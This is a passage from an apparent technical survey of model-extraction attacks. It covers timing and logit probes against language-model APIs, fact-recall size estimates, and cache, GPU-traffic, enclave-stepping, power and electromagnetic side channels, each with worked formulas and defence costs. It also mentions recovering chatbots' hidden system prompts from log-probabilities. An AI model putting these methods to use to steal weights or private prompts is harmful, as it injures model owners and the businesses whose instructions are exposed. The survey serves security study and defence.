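The attack needs a very large number of queries. The largest tests used 20,000 prompts with a million samples each, or about 800 billion tokens. At one dollar per million tokens, that would cost $800,000, and a customer sending 1,000 requests per second would need about 230 days. Even these tests did not recover the hidden dimension of Llama 3.1 8B, which is 4,096. The method searched between 1,655 and 3,077, so it could not have found that value.

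The average error was only 9% for mixtures of experts. Ellis and colleagues suggest that routing makes the pattern emerge sooner, but a simpler explanation is that all the mixtures of experts in their list have hidden dimensions of 2,048 or less, and smaller dimensions need fewer samples. DeepSeek-V3 has a hidden dimension of 7,168, much larger than any they tested.

A model's response times reveal its depth. Before a model produces its first token, it processes the whole prompt. In each layer, attention compares every token with the earlier ones, so for long prompts the processing time grows roughly with the square of the length. Ellis and colleagues use the formula T ≈ βLℓ²d + α, where T is the time, L the number of layers, ℓ the length of the prompt and d the hidden dimension. They obtain the constants β and α by timing open models with known dimensions.

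Suppose a reference model has 32 layers and a hidden dimension of 4,096, and the unknown model's time rises 1.5 times as steeply with ℓ². Then L × d for the unknown model is 1.5 × 32 × 4,096, or 196,608. If the first stage estimated the hidden dimension at 4,096, the model has 48 layers. If it estimated 3,072, which is 25% too low, the calculation gives 64 layers.

The parameter count comes from assuming that the model has the same proportions as Llama 3 8B. Each layer then holds about 13d² weights, and the two token tables add 2Vd, where V is the size of the vocabulary. The layers hold 10.5 billion weights in the 48-layer answer and 7.9 billion in the 64-layer answer. The formula is badly wrong for mixtures of experts. It gives 3.2 billion parameters for Qwen3-30B-A3B instead of 30.5 billion.

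For models with at least 3 billion parameters, the average error in depth and parameter count was about 53% when the researchers supplied the true hidden dimension. In another comparison, which used the estimated hidden dimension, the average errors were about 40% for the hidden dimension, 25% for depth and 65% for the parameter count. Errors for smaller models were often above 100%.

A real attacker might get less accurate results than the researchers, who took some of the models' true proportions from a registry and assumed they knew the exact vocabulary size. They also used each model's published dimensions to choose the prompt lengths. They timed one request at a time on hardware they controlled, while a commercial service handles many customers at once. The average error stayed at about 50% when they moved from one type of Nvidia chip to another, which is encouraging for the attacker,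 but they didn't test the timing method on varied commercial set-ups.

Newer designs can also make the timing formula inaccurate. In Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models, some layers use a form of attention whose computation doesn't grow with the square of the sequence length, so those models needed a different β. An attacker would have to recognize the design before choosing that value. Such changes don't always do much harm. OLMo 3 7B limits attention to nearby tokens in some layers, yet the estimate of its depth was off by only about 20%.

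Ellis and colleagues tested no closed model. They conclude that current interfaces don't fully hide a model's architecture, and their results support this for a service that returns log-probabilities to a customer with a very large budget. Returning only text would probably defeat the first stage, which the timing stage depends on.

### Estimating size from what a model knows

Another approach needs only the text of a model's answers. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) estimates a model's size from how many obscure facts it can recall. A model has to store a fact such as the year a small museum opened, because it can't work it out as it could the answer to a logic puzzle. If the year could be any of 500, storing it takes about 9 bits. Earlier experiments suggest that models store some 2 to 4 bits of facts per parameter, so a model needs more parameters to store more facts.

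Li wrote 1,400 questions in seven grades of obscurity and removed 89 that were ambiguous or wrong. Some ask for founding dates, others for the research area of a little-known computer scientist and an example of the person's work. A model's score is its average over the seven grades. Among 93 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters, each tenfold increase in size added about 15.9 percentage points to the score. Inverting this relation gives an estimate of a model's size from its score.

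To test the method, Li left out each open model in turn and estimated its size from the others. The estimate was within a factor of two of the true size for 72% of the models and within a factor of three for 86%. The 90% range runs from the estimate divided by about 3.2 to the estimate multiplied by about 3.2, so the sizes of closed models remain very uncertain.

| Model | Score | Estimated parameters | 90% range |
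|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82.6% | 4.7 trillion | 1.5 to 15.1 trillion |
| Claude Fable 5 | 80.5% | 3.5 trillion | 1.1 to 11.2 trillion |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 76.5% | 2.0 trillion | 0.6 to 6.3 trillion |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 0.24 trillion | 0.07 to 0.75 trillion |

These ranges may be too narrow at the top, because only two open models with more than about a trillion parameters were available for comparison. GPT-4 offers a loose check. Its score of 68.6% corresponds to about 630 billion parameters, with a range of roughly 200 billion to 2 trillion. Press accounts put its size at about 1.8 trillion, which is just inside that range.

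The biggest problem is that the score depends on how a model behaves as well as what it knows. A model that declines to answer when it is unsure gets no credit for facts it has stored. The estimates for Claude Opus without reasoning fall from 1.3 trillion parameters for version 4.6 to 538 billion for 4.7 and 236 billion for 4.8. Li attributes this to more frequent refusals and treats such estimates as lower bounds. The method is also far off for some open models, giving about 18 billion parameters for Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion, and about 490 billion for Nvidia's Nemotron-70B.

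Reasoning before answering also changes the score. It added 17.3 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which multiplies the estimated size by about 12 even though the number of parameters stays the same. This case is extreme, since the average gain over 30 models was 2.3 points, but someone studying a closed model can't tell whether that model is another extreme case.

### Estimating size from price and speed

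To produce a token, a chip has to read from memory the weights that the token uses, and this often takes longer than the arithmetic. Suppose a group of chips reads 10 terabytes per second. A model with 100 billion active parameters at 8 bits each fills 100 gigabytes, so the chips can read it 100 times per second and give a single customer at most 100 tokens per second. An outsider who sees that speed and knows the hardware can work backward to estimate the number of active parameters. Price also gives evidence of size, since a larger model needs more chip time per token.

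The outsider, however, has to guess the hardware and the number format. If the company stores the weights at 4 bits, the same model can run at 200 tokens per second, and someone who assumes 8 bits will conclude that it has 50 billion active parameters. A price also reflects a profit margin or a subsidy, which the company can change at any time.

Services also process many customers' requests in a batch, so that the chips read a weight once and use it for several requests. This lowers the cost per token but can slow down each customer's answer. In a mixture-of-experts model, batching also means the chips must read more of the experts. If each layer of gpt-oss-120b assigned 100 tokens to four experts each at random, the batch would use about 96% of the layer's experts. A model's speed can therefore reflect its active parameters, its total parameters or something in between, depending on how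 busy the service is.

Li says that estimates of a model's size from price and speed are uncertain by a factor of two or more, which he considers better than the factor of 3.2 for his own method, based on factual recall. But "two or more" has no upper limit, while he checked his own method against 93 models of known size.

The main distortions differ by method. Some entries in the table are inferred from how the methods work and have not been tested directly.

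| Method | Mixture of experts | Quantization | Batching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimensions of the logits | The hidden dimension is right but reveals little about total size | Rounding blurs the fall in the singular values | Small differences between runs can add false dimensions |
| Response timing | The standard formula misses most of the experts | Faster arithmetic makes the model look shallower | Waiting for other requests can make it look deeper |
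| Factual recall | Tracks total parameters better than active ones | Severe quantization may erase facts and lower the estimate | Almost no effect |
| Price and speed | Reflects active parameters most at low traffic | Makes the model look smaller | Larger batches lower the price but can slow the answers |

Factual recall is the best of these methods for estimating the total size of a closed mixture-of-experts model, but total parameters explained only 67% of the variation in mixture-of-experts models' scores, compared with 41% for active parameters. None of these methods gives the exact hidden dimension, as the 2024 attacks did, and all are too imprecise to give a rival a usable configuration file.

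### Closing the leak, and what honest users lose

Removing logit bias stops the cheap attacks, but it also prevents customers from using it to ban words or force answers into a fixed format. Carlini and colleagues propose letting customers block tokens but not raise or lower their logits by chosen amounts. This would stop their attack and keep some of the uses.

A milder restriction is to let customers use logit bias or see log-probabilities, but not both in one query. This makes the attack about ten times more expensive but doesn't prevent it. Finlayson and colleagues thought OpenAI was relying on such costs. They warned that once someone maps the space a model's outputs occupy and publishes the result, others can reconstruct full lists much more cheaply.

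Removing log-probabilities would also block the first stage of NightVision, but developers use log-probabilities to see how confident a model is in an answer, for example to decide when a person should check it. Finlayson and colleagues argue that customers also benefit from the leak, because changes in a model's output space reveal whether the company has quietly replaced or retrained the model. They recommend leaving the interfaces unchanged.

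A service could add random noise to the log-probabilities, but enough noise to conceal the hidden dimension might make them less useful. If the noise changes with every query, an attacker can repeat a query 100 times and average the results, which cuts the noise to a tenth. Averaging doesn't reduce the noise if it stays the same each time a query is repeated.

Rounding affects honest users less, since they rarely need more than two or three digits. Carlini and colleagues recovered the dimensions of 16-bit models despite the rounding inside them, so a service would have to round more coarsely. Neither 2024 paper shows how coarsely, or how much an attacker could recover by collecting more data.

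A cleverer option is to disguise the hidden dimension. The company adds extra columns to W and multiplies them by random numbers small enough not to affect the answers noticeably. The attacker then finds a plausible but wrong dimension. Carlini and colleagues made GPT-2 Small look as if it had a hidden dimension of 1,024 instead of 768. Removing the weakness from the architecture can require many more weights. One proposal puts a non-linear step between two final layers, and the second layer needs more weights than the square of the vocabulary size, or more than 10 billion for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens.

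Companies can also watch for suspicious queries. Millions of repetitions of random characters are easy to notice, at least when they come from a single account. To catch someone who spreads the queries over many accounts, a company has to store and compare all its customers' queries, which raises privacy problems. Limiting the number of biased queries per prompt has the same drawback. Carlini and colleagues warn that attackers have often found ways around such detection systems.

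Timing is the hardest to hide. A service can add random delays, but NightVision already averages 100 requests at each prompt length, so the delays would have to be long. Fixed delays would hide more, but customers with short prompts would have to wait as long as those with long ones. Ellis and colleagues call for defences against timing attacks but don't measure their drawbacks. Since the timing estimates are rough and depend on an estimate of the hidden dimension, most companies would do better to protect the log-probabilities and leave response times alone.

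Keeping the hidden dimension secret hardly justifies, on its own, taking useful functions from customers. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning the output layer. But log-probabilities also reveal information that companies and their customers have better reason to protect. *What do your logits know?* finds that even the top 20 logits can expose details of the input that nobody asked the model about. Nazir and colleagues use the low-dimensional structure to recover hidden prompts, such as the private instructions a business gives its chatbot. In one test on Llama 2 Chat, they recovered 60% of the prompts word for word, compared with 17% for the best earlier method.

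## Reading architecture from shared processors, memory and enclaves

A program running on the same machine as a model can time individual steps of the calculation, which often reveals the type and width of each layer. A customer timing a remote service can estimate the model's shape only roughly.

Researchers have studied attackers in three positions. A customer of a cloud service may run a program on the same processor as someone else's model. A person who owns a device, such as a car, can attach instruments to the computer inside it. The operator of a server controls all its software and can copy the weights straight out of memory, unless the model runs in an enclave, in which case the operator needs a side channel.

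### How a matrix multiplication shows up in a cache

A processor works much faster than its main memory, so it keeps copies of recently used code and data in small, fast stores called caches. On many processors, all the cores share the largest cache. A program can detect whether code or data is in the cache by timing a read.

Attackers use cache timing in two ways. In Flush+Reload, the attacker and the victim share one copy of some code, such as a mathematics library. The attacker removes a piece of that code from the cache, waits, and reads it again. A fast read means the victim has used the code in the meantime. In Prime+Probe, the attacker fills part of the cache with its own data and later checks which pieces have become slow to read because the victim's activity pushed them out. Prime+Probe is noisier but doesn't need shared code, and most cloud providers have turned off the memory sharing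 that Flush+Reload depends on.

Both methods reveal which code ran and when, but not the numbers it worked on. Yan, Fletcher and Torrellas (2020), in *Cache Telepathy*, showed that this is enough to work out most of an image classifier's architecture. Their attack works because the sizes of the matrices a network multiplies give the dimensions of its layers. In a fully connected layer, where every neuron takes input from every neuron in the previous layer, the weight matrix has a row for each input and a column for each output. A convolutional layer slides small filters over the picture, and software usually rearranges this into a matrix multiplication in which the matrix of filters has one row for each filter.

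Fast libraries cut large matrices into blocks that fit in the cache and loop over the blocks. Yan and colleagues studied OpenBLAS, an open-source library, whose blocks were 512 rows high on their test machine. Their program checked two of the library's functions every 2,000 clock cycles to count how often the victim called them, which gives the number of blocks. A matrix rarely divides evenly, so OpenBLAS splits what is left over into two equal, smaller blocks at the end. The attacker finds their size from how much less time they take:

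m = (i − 2) × P + 2 × P × t₁/t₀

Here m is the number of rows, i the number of blocks, P the block height, t₀ the time for a full block and t₁ the time for a small one. If P is 512 and the attacker counts five blocks, the last of which takes 0.75 times as long as a full one, then m is 3 × 512 + 2 × 512 × 0.75, or 2,304. Similar formulas give the other two dimensions of the multiplication. The method gives only a range for some small matrices, because it needs both full and partial blocks to compare.

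The attacker can narrow such a range using the rules that a working network has to obey. Each row of a filter matrix holds D × R² weights, where D is the number of channels that the previous layer produced and R is the width of the filter. For one layer of ResNet-50, the measurements put the length of a row between 68 and 384, and D at about 118. The filter must therefore have a width of 1, which gives about 118 weights per row, because a width of 2 would give about 472, above the upper limit of 384.

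The same rules help the attacker work out how the layers connect. If no whole number fits, one layer can't feed directly into the next. An unusually long pause between two multiplications suggests that the program is adding the output of an earlier layer, as ResNet does. The attacker can also distinguish some activation functions (the non-linear functions applied after a layer), because sigmoid and tanh normally call the standard mathematics library and ReLU doesn't.

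### From trillions of candidates to sixteen

Yan and colleagues measured their attack's success by counting the architectures an attacker would still have to consider. They allowed 32 possible numbers of filters and 11 filter widths for each convolutional layer, or 352 combinations. The classifier VGG-16 has five distinct convolutional layers, so there are 352⁵, or about 5.4 trillion, candidate architectures. The table shows how many remain after the attack, for OpenBLAS and Intel's MKL library.

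| What the attacker observes | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.4 × 10¹² | 6 × 10⁴⁶ |
| OpenBLAS, with either method | 16 | 512 |
| MKL, with Flush+Reload | 64 | 6,144 |
| MKL, with Prime+Probe | 1,936 | 5.7 × 10¹⁵ |

The numbers in the first row depend heavily on what one counts. Yan and colleagues' 2018 preprint gives more than 10³⁵ candidates for VGG-16, which is about what one gets by counting all 13 convolutional and three fully connected layers separately. The number of candidates left after the attack is more informative, because it determines how much work the attacker still has to do.

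An attacker who wants a working copy has to train the remaining candidates and see which performs best. Yan and colleagues assumed that each would take two days on one GPU, at about $3 an hour. Sixteen candidates would then cost about $2,000, 512 about $74,000 and 6,144 more than $884,000. An attacker could probably pay less by training each candidate briefly and dropping the poor ones. No budget would cover the 5.7 × 10¹⁵ candidates in the last row. That number is so large because MKL multiplies small matrices in a simpler way, without copying blocks, and Prime+Probe couldn't detect the pattern.

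The test conditions favoured the attacker. Yan and colleagues used a four-core workstation, with the model running as a single thread on one core and the attacking program on another. In a real cloud, the attacker would first have to get a program onto the same processor as the model. Many threads and other customers' programs would then disturb the measurements. The attacker also needs to know which library the model uses, although only a few are popular.

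Other cache attacks recover less detail or make fewer assumptions. *Security Analysis of Deep Neural Networks Operating in the Presence of Cache Side-Channel Attacks* (2018) presents DeepRecon, which monitors functions in the machine-learning software. It finds the number and types of layers but not their widths. The attacker can compare the sequence with published networks, which may be enough if the developer started from a public model. *A Survey on Side-Channel-based Reverse Engineering Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Zuzak and colleagues, 2022) describes GANRED, which doesn't need a shared library. The attacker builds a network layer by layer and adjusts each layer until the cache activity matches the victim's. GANRED reconstructed the exact structure of AlexNet and three versions of VGG.

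### DeepSniffer and the traffic of a graphics chip

Most large networks run on graphics chips (GPUs), where software may compute the same kind of layer in several different ways, so a formula fitted to one library is of little use. In *DeepSniffer*, Hu, Liang and colleagues (2020) instead trained a model to recognize layers from the GPU's memory traffic.

The assumed attacker has one device, such as the computer in a partly self-driving car, and wants to attack every other device with the same model. The attacker taps the GPU's connections to its memory and to the main processor. Encrypting the data wouldn't stop the attack, because the attacker needs only the addresses, sizes and times of the transfers.

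A GPU carries out a layer by running one or more small programs called kernels. DeepSniffer records five things about each kernel:

- how long it runs;
- how much data it reads;
- how much data it writes;
- the ratio of its input to its output;
- how many kernels earlier the GPU produced the data that it reads.

These measurements are ambiguous on their own. A classifier that labelled each kernel separately got 30% wrong on average, and more than half wrong in deep networks. Hu and colleagues therefore borrowed a method from speech recognition, which distinguishes similar sounds using the likelihood that one word follows another. Layers also have a typical order. A ReLU often follows a convolution, but a fully connected layer seldom directly follows one. DeepSniffer combines the measurements with these patterns to find the most probable sequence of layers.

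The labelling model can be small. In a preprint of the work, *Neural Network Model Extraction Attacks in Edge Devices by Hearing Architectural Hints* (2019), it is a recurrent network (one that processes a sequence step by step) with one hidden layer of 128 cells. Hu and colleagues generated 8,500 random networks to train and validate it, then tested it on well-known designs such as VGG, ResNet and NASNet. They report that the recovered architectures differed very little from the real ones.

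The memory addresses show how the layers connect. If a layer reads from an address that an earlier layer wrote to, it uses that layer's output. The amounts of data transferred indicate the layers' sizes, though less reliably. ReLU kernels fetch over 98% of their input from memory instead of the cache, so the amount they read from memory is close to the size of the layer's input. Several sets of dimensions usually fit the estimated sizes, and DeepSniffer picks one at random.

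Hu and colleagues then tested whether an architecture with partly guessed dimensions helps an attacker make adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that cause a classifier to give a wrong answer. The attacker trains a substitute network, finds changes that fool it, and tries the same changes on the victim. With the architecture that DeepSniffer recovered, 75.9% of these attempts succeeded, compared with 14.6% to 25.5% without knowledge of the architecture.

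This is good evidence that a roughly correct architecture helps an attacker fool a model. It is weaker evidence about theft, because a substitute can share the original's weaknesses without being an accurate copy. The researchers also used the GPU's own performance counters to emulate tapping the connection, rather than tapping a real one, and they did so on only one type of chip, the Nvidia K40 from 2013. A real attacker would have to cope with faster memory and any errors from the tapping equipment.

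Some attacks on GPUs need no instruments. In MoSConS, which Liu and colleagues also describe, the attacker's program takes turns with the victim's on the same GPU and measures how the victim uses it. The attack worked with high accuracy on an Nvidia GTX 1080 Ti, a gaming GPU. UMProbe, the attack in *Demystifying Arch-hints for Model Extraction* (2022), exploits unified memory, which lets a GPU and the main processor share one set of addresses. It recovered the sequence of layers with 95% accuracy for almost all the networks tested.

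### Stepping through an enclave one instruction at a time

An enclave such as Intel's SGX hides the weights from the operating system, which still decides when the program runs and can interrupt it at any time. The published tool SGX-Step uses the processor's timer to interrupt an enclave after almost every instruction.

Park, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *DNN Latency Sequencing*, used SGX-Step to record how long each instruction took. A single time reveals little, because most instructions take only a few cycles and the measurements are noisy. A long run of them forms a pattern, however, and different parts of a machine-learning library produce different patterns. The attack has two stages:

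1. A neural network works out which function of the library each instruction belongs to. The order of the functions gives the type of each layer, since a convolution and a fully connected layer call different ones.
2. A statistical model follows the path that the program takes inside the most informative functions and counts how often it goes around each loop. If the loop that adds the biases runs 64 times, for example, the layer has 64 outputs.

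To prepare, the researchers ran 300 random networks of their own and recorded ten runs of each. They then attacked 100 other random networks in each of three libraries, averaging fifty runs per network for the first library, Darknet. The attack found the correct number of layers every time.

| Library | Average share of components correct | Worst network | Number of filters correct | Max-pooling size correct |
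|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darknet | 97.3% | 75.0% | 96% | 71% |
| TensorFlow Lite | 96.4% | 68.2% | 89% | 58% |
| ONNX Runtime | 93.6% | 65.5% | 83% | 72% |

Max-pooling layers, which shrink an image by keeping only the largest value in each small area, were the hardest to read correctly. In Darknet, only one function reveals their size, so an attacker who misreads it has no other source for correcting the error.

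Park and colleagues also used the recovered architectures to make adversarial examples. On LeNet, a small classifier, 57.8% of 500 altered pictures fooled the victim, compared with 34.0% for the best of four standard architectures. On VGG-7 the figures were 83.4% and 46.0%. The recovered architectures improved the attack, though by less than DeepSniffer's did, and they again contained a few errors. Such errors would still stop an attacker from solving equations for the weights.

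The attacker needs full control of the machine's software and must know the exact version of the library. Park and colleagues also set aside one core for the enclave and fixed the processor's speed to reduce noise. A dishonest cloud operator could do all this, and enclaves are meant to protect against that kind of attacker. The researchers tested only convolutional networks in SGX enclaves, but they expect the method to extend to other networks and to other makers' enclaves, for which similar stepping tools exist.

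### Leaks that reach the weights

Cache activity normally reveals nothing about the weights, because the processor performs the same steps whatever their values. It can reveal something about them when the software or the chip takes a shortcut for certain numbers.

*Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (2025) recovers weights and biases by observing which pages of memory an SGX enclave uses, which the machine's operator can see. Software libraries often calculate functions such as the exponential by different code paths for different inputs, and these paths can use different pages. The attacker varies one input of the network until the path changes, which shows that the neuron's weighted sum has crossed a particular value. Suppose the path changes at sums of 1 and 3, and the input has to be 2 and 6 to reach them. Then 2w + b = 1 and 6w + b = 3, so the weight w is 0.5 and the bias b is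 0. In a test on a small network with 11 inputs, the attack recovered all the first layer's weights and biases with an average error below 1%. It recovered deeper layers only in part and under special conditions, because an attacker can't set their inputs directly.

*THOR* (Dizani, Ghanbari and colleagues, 2025) found that AMX, the matrix multiplication unit in recent Intel server processors, finishes sooner when the numbers include zeros. A thousand multiplications took 54,005 cycles on average without zeros and 38,747 with only zeros. The researchers reported this to Intel in May 2024, and Intel confirmed it.

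Their attack finds out which weights are zero. The attacker sends a random pattern of zero and non-zero inputs, then the opposite pattern, and notes which takes longer. A non-zero input slows the calculation only if it is multiplied by a non-zero weight, so the slower pattern tends to have more of its non-zero inputs at non-zero weights. After many random patterns, the attacker can tell which weights are non-zero. The attacker can be an ordinary user on the same server, and putting the model in an enclave doesn't prevent this.

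The results so far are modest. On a network with a single layer, the attack classified 60% of 64 weights correctly after 5 minutes and all of them after 50, a rate of 76.8 weights per hour. It reveals only whether each weight is zero. At that rate, checking the 116.8 billion weights of gpt-oss-120b would take over 170,000 years, even if the attack worked on deeper layers. A more realistic danger is that someone finds a faster way to exploit the same weakness. Custom AI chips can have a similar weakness. Liu and colleagues describe an attack on a chip that saves memory by not storing zeros. By counting the values the chip stored, the attacker could express the unknown weights in terms of the biases.

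### Could this work on a large language model?

None of these experiments attacked a language model as large as the ones companies sell access to. DeepSniffer's labels don't include attention layers. Hu and colleagues think other layer types would be easy to add, which is plausible, but they didn't try adding attention.

In some ways, a language model would be an easier target than an image classifier. An image classifier's layers differ in shape, which is why VGG-16 has trillions of candidate architectures, while most language models repeat nearly the same layer dozens of times. If the width is a multiple of 128 up to 16,384 and there are at most 128 layers, there are only 16,384 combinations of width and depth, before counting attention heads and experts. An attacker who measured one layer precisely and counted the repetitions would know most of the architecture.

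Even stepping through an enclave might be feasible. If gpt-oss-120b ran on an ordinary processor that handled 32 weights per instruction, one layer would take about 4 million multiplication instructions per token, about the length of an average Darknet trace in Park and colleagues' experiments. The attacker wouldn't need to record all 36 layers in detail.

The harder part is getting a program onto the same hardware as the model, because companies usually run their largest models on servers full of GPUs that no other customer shares. They also split large matrices among several chips. The query matrix of gpt-oss-120b has 4,096 columns, but if a company divided it among eight chips, someone watching one chip would see only 512. To work out the full width, the attacker would have to know how the company had divided the model. Batching also makes the number of tokens in each multiplication change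 with the traffic, but the attacker could probably deal with this by looking for the dimensions that stay the same.

The people best placed to carry out these attacks are therefore those who run the data centre or can enter it. Unless the company uses enclaves, they could take the weights directly. In 2021 the Hermes Attack showed that someone who records unencrypted traffic between a server's processor and its GPU can rebuild a model that works as well as the original. Newer GPUs, such as Nvidia's H100, can encrypt this traffic. For now, these side channels seem a greater threat to models in cars, phones and small shared servers than to the leading language models.

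### What the defences cost

The most obvious defence is to stop strangers from sharing the hardware. Renting whole machines prevents the cache attacks on shared servers, and the main cost is idle capacity. Where sharing is necessary, Intel's Cache Allocation Technology can give each program its own part of the largest cache. Yan and colleagues expect this to block the interference their attack relies on. They also list proposed cache designs that would block it with "moderate performance degradation".

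One of these designs, CEASER, scrambles the position of data in the cache and regularly changes the scrambling. The first analysis of CEASER found that moving an amount of data equal to 1% of what the program used was enough to resist attacks for years, with a negligible slowdown. Faster attacks appeared within a year, and resisting them would have required moving so much more data that the original design became impractical. A small measured slowdown is therefore reassuring only if the protection also survives new attacks.

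Changing the mathematics library is less promising. Working without blocks would remove the pattern that Cache Telepathy relies on, but Yan and colleagues reject this because the cache would perform very poorly. Milder changes to the blocks make the attack only slightly harder. Telepathic Headache, another proposal, multiplies the blocks in a random order, which greatly increases the number of candidates. Liu and colleagues point out that it doesn't stop attacks such as GANRED, which don't depend on the block pattern.

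Cryptographers have long written constant-time code, in which neither the steps nor their timing depends on secret values. Compilers can help by removing branches that depend on a secret. This works well for activation functions that branch, since they are a small part of the calculation. Park and colleagues argue that it would do little against their attack, which recognizes whole functions by their timing patterns. Hiding the architecture would require networks of different shapes to do the same amount of work, so a small network would have to run as slowly as the largest one it could be mistaken for. Dizani and colleagues also consider constant-time methods often unsuitable for AI, because speed matters so much.

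Decoy operations hide the real calculation among useless ones. Liu and colleagues describe a defence for memory traffic that combines extra reads and writes, random addresses, and shuffling of each layer's data before use. The number of possible architectures then grows exponentially, and the chip makes far fewer memory accesses than it would with oblivious RAM, the general method for hiding access patterns. Other tools rewrite the network so that it gives the same answers with a different architecture. Park and colleagues note that the rewritten network also works well, so an attacker may be content to copy it.

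The best protection against stepping through an enclave is AEX-Notify, a feature of newer Intel processors. When the enclave resumes after an interrupt, its own code runs first and prepares the memory it will need, which makes it difficult to stop the program after exactly one instruction. Intel's development kit has supported the feature since version 2.22. Park and colleagues name seven other kits that didn't yet support it, so many enclaves probably remain open to the attack even on processors that have the feature.

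For the AMX leak, Dizani and colleagues suggest keeping the unit permanently active, because the timing difference is measurable only after the unit has been idle. They found that this uses 2.59% to 12.33% more power and speeds up calculations, since the unit never has to wake up. A server handling a constant stream of requests may already keep the unit active most of the time, and would then leak less without any change.

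## Reading architecture and weights from power use and electromagnetic emissions

The cache and timing attacks mostly need a program on the victim's machine, but an attacker with a sensor can measure the machine from outside. The current a chip draws and the weak radio waves it gives off both depend on what it is calculating. Researchers have used these signals to identify the layers of a network and, on small devices, to recover some of its weights.

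### How a signal gives away a layer or a weight

A chip stores each bit as a voltage. Changing a bit moves electric charge, so the chip uses more power when it changes many bits at once. Moving charge also creates an electromagnetic field, which a small probe or an antenna can pick up. Researchers first used side channels in the 1990s, to attack smartcards, according to *CNN architecture extraction on edge GPU* (2024).

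The shape of a single recording, or trace, can reveal the architecture. Convolutions, pooling layers and fully connected layers use the chip's circuits differently, so each produces a recognizable stretch of signal. On a simple processor, how long a layer takes shows how many neurons it has. Among activation functions, ReLU and softmax take visibly different amounts of time, while sigmoid and tanh take about equally long but draw power in different patterns.

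Recovering a weight takes many traces. The attacker runs the network on known inputs, guesses values for the weight, and predicts how strong the signal should be for each input if a guess is right. A common prediction is the Hamming weight, the number of 1s in the binary result. The attacker then calculates how well each guess's predictions correlate with the measurements.

Suppose a chip multiplies its input by a secret weight, which is 3, 5, 7 or 10. If the input is 3 and the weight is 5, the product is 15, or 1111 in binary, so its Hamming weight is 4.

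| Input | Measured signal | 1s if the weight is 3 | 1s if it is 5 | 1s if it is 7 | 1s if it is 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8.1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | 6.3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 7 | 5.8 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 9 | 7.9 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| 11 | 10.2 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Correlation with the signal | | −0.59 | 0.99 | 0.36 | 0.99 |

The measurements rule out 3 and 7 but fit 5 and 10 equally well, because doubling a binary number only shifts its digits and leaves the number of 1s the same.

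An attacker can distinguish the two guesses once the chip adds the product to an earlier result. Suppose the total so far is 1 and the next input is 3. A weight of 5 makes the new total 16, and a weight of 10 makes it 31. The number of bits that change, called the Hamming distance, is two when the total goes from 00001 to 10000 and four when it goes from 00001 to 11111.

A layer's output is a long sum of such products, which the chip builds up as sⱼ = sⱼ₋₁ + wⱼxⱼ, where xⱼ is an input, wⱼ is its weight and sⱼ is the total so far. An attacker who knows the inputs and the earlier weights can calculate sⱼ₋₁ and has only wⱼ left to guess. Real chips do many other things at the same time, so attackers need thousands or millions of traces instead of five.

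### From microcontrollers to Google's Edge TPU

Batina, Bhasin and colleagues (2018), in *CSI Neural Network*, showed that this works on an ARM Cortex-M3, a small, cheap processor. They reported recovering the number of layers and neurons, the activation functions and the weights. *BlackJack* (2023), which repeated the attack to test a defence, reports that the copies made in the original attack lost less than 1% in accuracy.

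Google's Edge TPU is a much faster chip, built to run neural networks on small devices, and Google keeps its design secret. In *TPUXtract*, Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025) recovered the architecture of models running on it. They removed the fan and heat sink from a Coral Dev Board, scanned the chip in a 10 by 10 grid, and placed a probe where the signal was strongest.

Earlier attackers trained a classifier on traces from many networks, but such a classifier fails on layers that its training examples didn't include. Kurian and colleagues instead recorded traces for comparison during the attack. They ran candidate versions of the first layer on the chip, kept the one whose trace best matched the victim's, and then added candidates for the second layer. If each layer of a 20-layer network has 1,000 possible settings, this method takes 20,000 comparisons, whereas testing every complete network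 would take 10⁶⁰.

The method reached 99.91% accuracy on real models such as MobileNet V3, Inception V3 and ResNet-50, but it doesn't recover weights. NC State, the researchers' university, says they told Google about the weakness.

Kurian and colleagues also cast some doubt on the earlier attack by Batina and colleagues, listing it as unsuccessful at recovering weights from a 32-bit microcontroller. The Cortex-M3 is a 32-bit microcontroller, so the earlier result may be more reliable for the other chip Batina and colleagues attacked, the simpler 8-bit ATmega328P.

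### Recovering weights from a graphics chip

GPUs are harder targets because they run many calculations in parallel and don't always schedule them at the same moment. *BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2023) still recovered weights from two small Nvidia computers, the Jetson Nano and the Jetson Orin Nano. The target model was EfficientNet-B0, a real image classifier design, filled with random weights.

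On the Jetson Nano, the network used 16-bit weights. The researchers needed up to 20 million traces, which took ten days to record and another day or two to align. They then tested about 35,000 possible values for each weight, which took six minutes, and recovered 9,564 parameters from the first two layers.

The Orin Nano ran the network with 8-bit weights, which take fewer guesses to recover. An average of 300,000 traces was enough, and each weight took five minutes. But the researchers recovered only 316 parameters, all from the first layer. In later layers, one instruction adds up four products, so an attacker would have to guess four weights together, with 4.3 billion possible combinations. An attacker could avoid this by setting three of the four inputs to zero, but can't easily control the inputs of a deep layer.

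*BarraCUDA* targeted the GPU's general-purpose circuits. Large models rely more on Tensor Cores, which multiply small matrices in a single instruction. *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) attacked Tensor Cores on an Orin Nano. A GPU runs its threads in groups of 32, and several threads in a group multiply the same weight by different inputs at once. *BarraCUDA* predicted the power use of one thread and treated the rest as noise, whereas *Kraken* adds up the predictions for the whole group. It can also combine several points in a trace where the chip uses the same weight.

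The researchers recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a small network, using 100,000 traces on average and about 10,000 in the best case they show. *BarraCUDA* needed an average of 300,000 for 8-bit weights, so the average fell about threefold, though on a harder target. The researchers instead compare their result with the "millions" of traces they cite for *BarraCUDA*. They also chose the inputs so that each result depended on a single weight.

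### ModelSpy: reading an architecture through a wall

All these attackers held a probe close to the chip. *Peering Inside the Black-Box*, by Xiao, Feng and colleagues, presents ModelSpy, which reads a model's architecture from several metres away. The study won a Distinguished Paper Award at the NDSS security conference in 2026, according to AlphaGalileo's *AI Blueprints Stolen with a Single Antenna... Countermeasures Also Proposed*.

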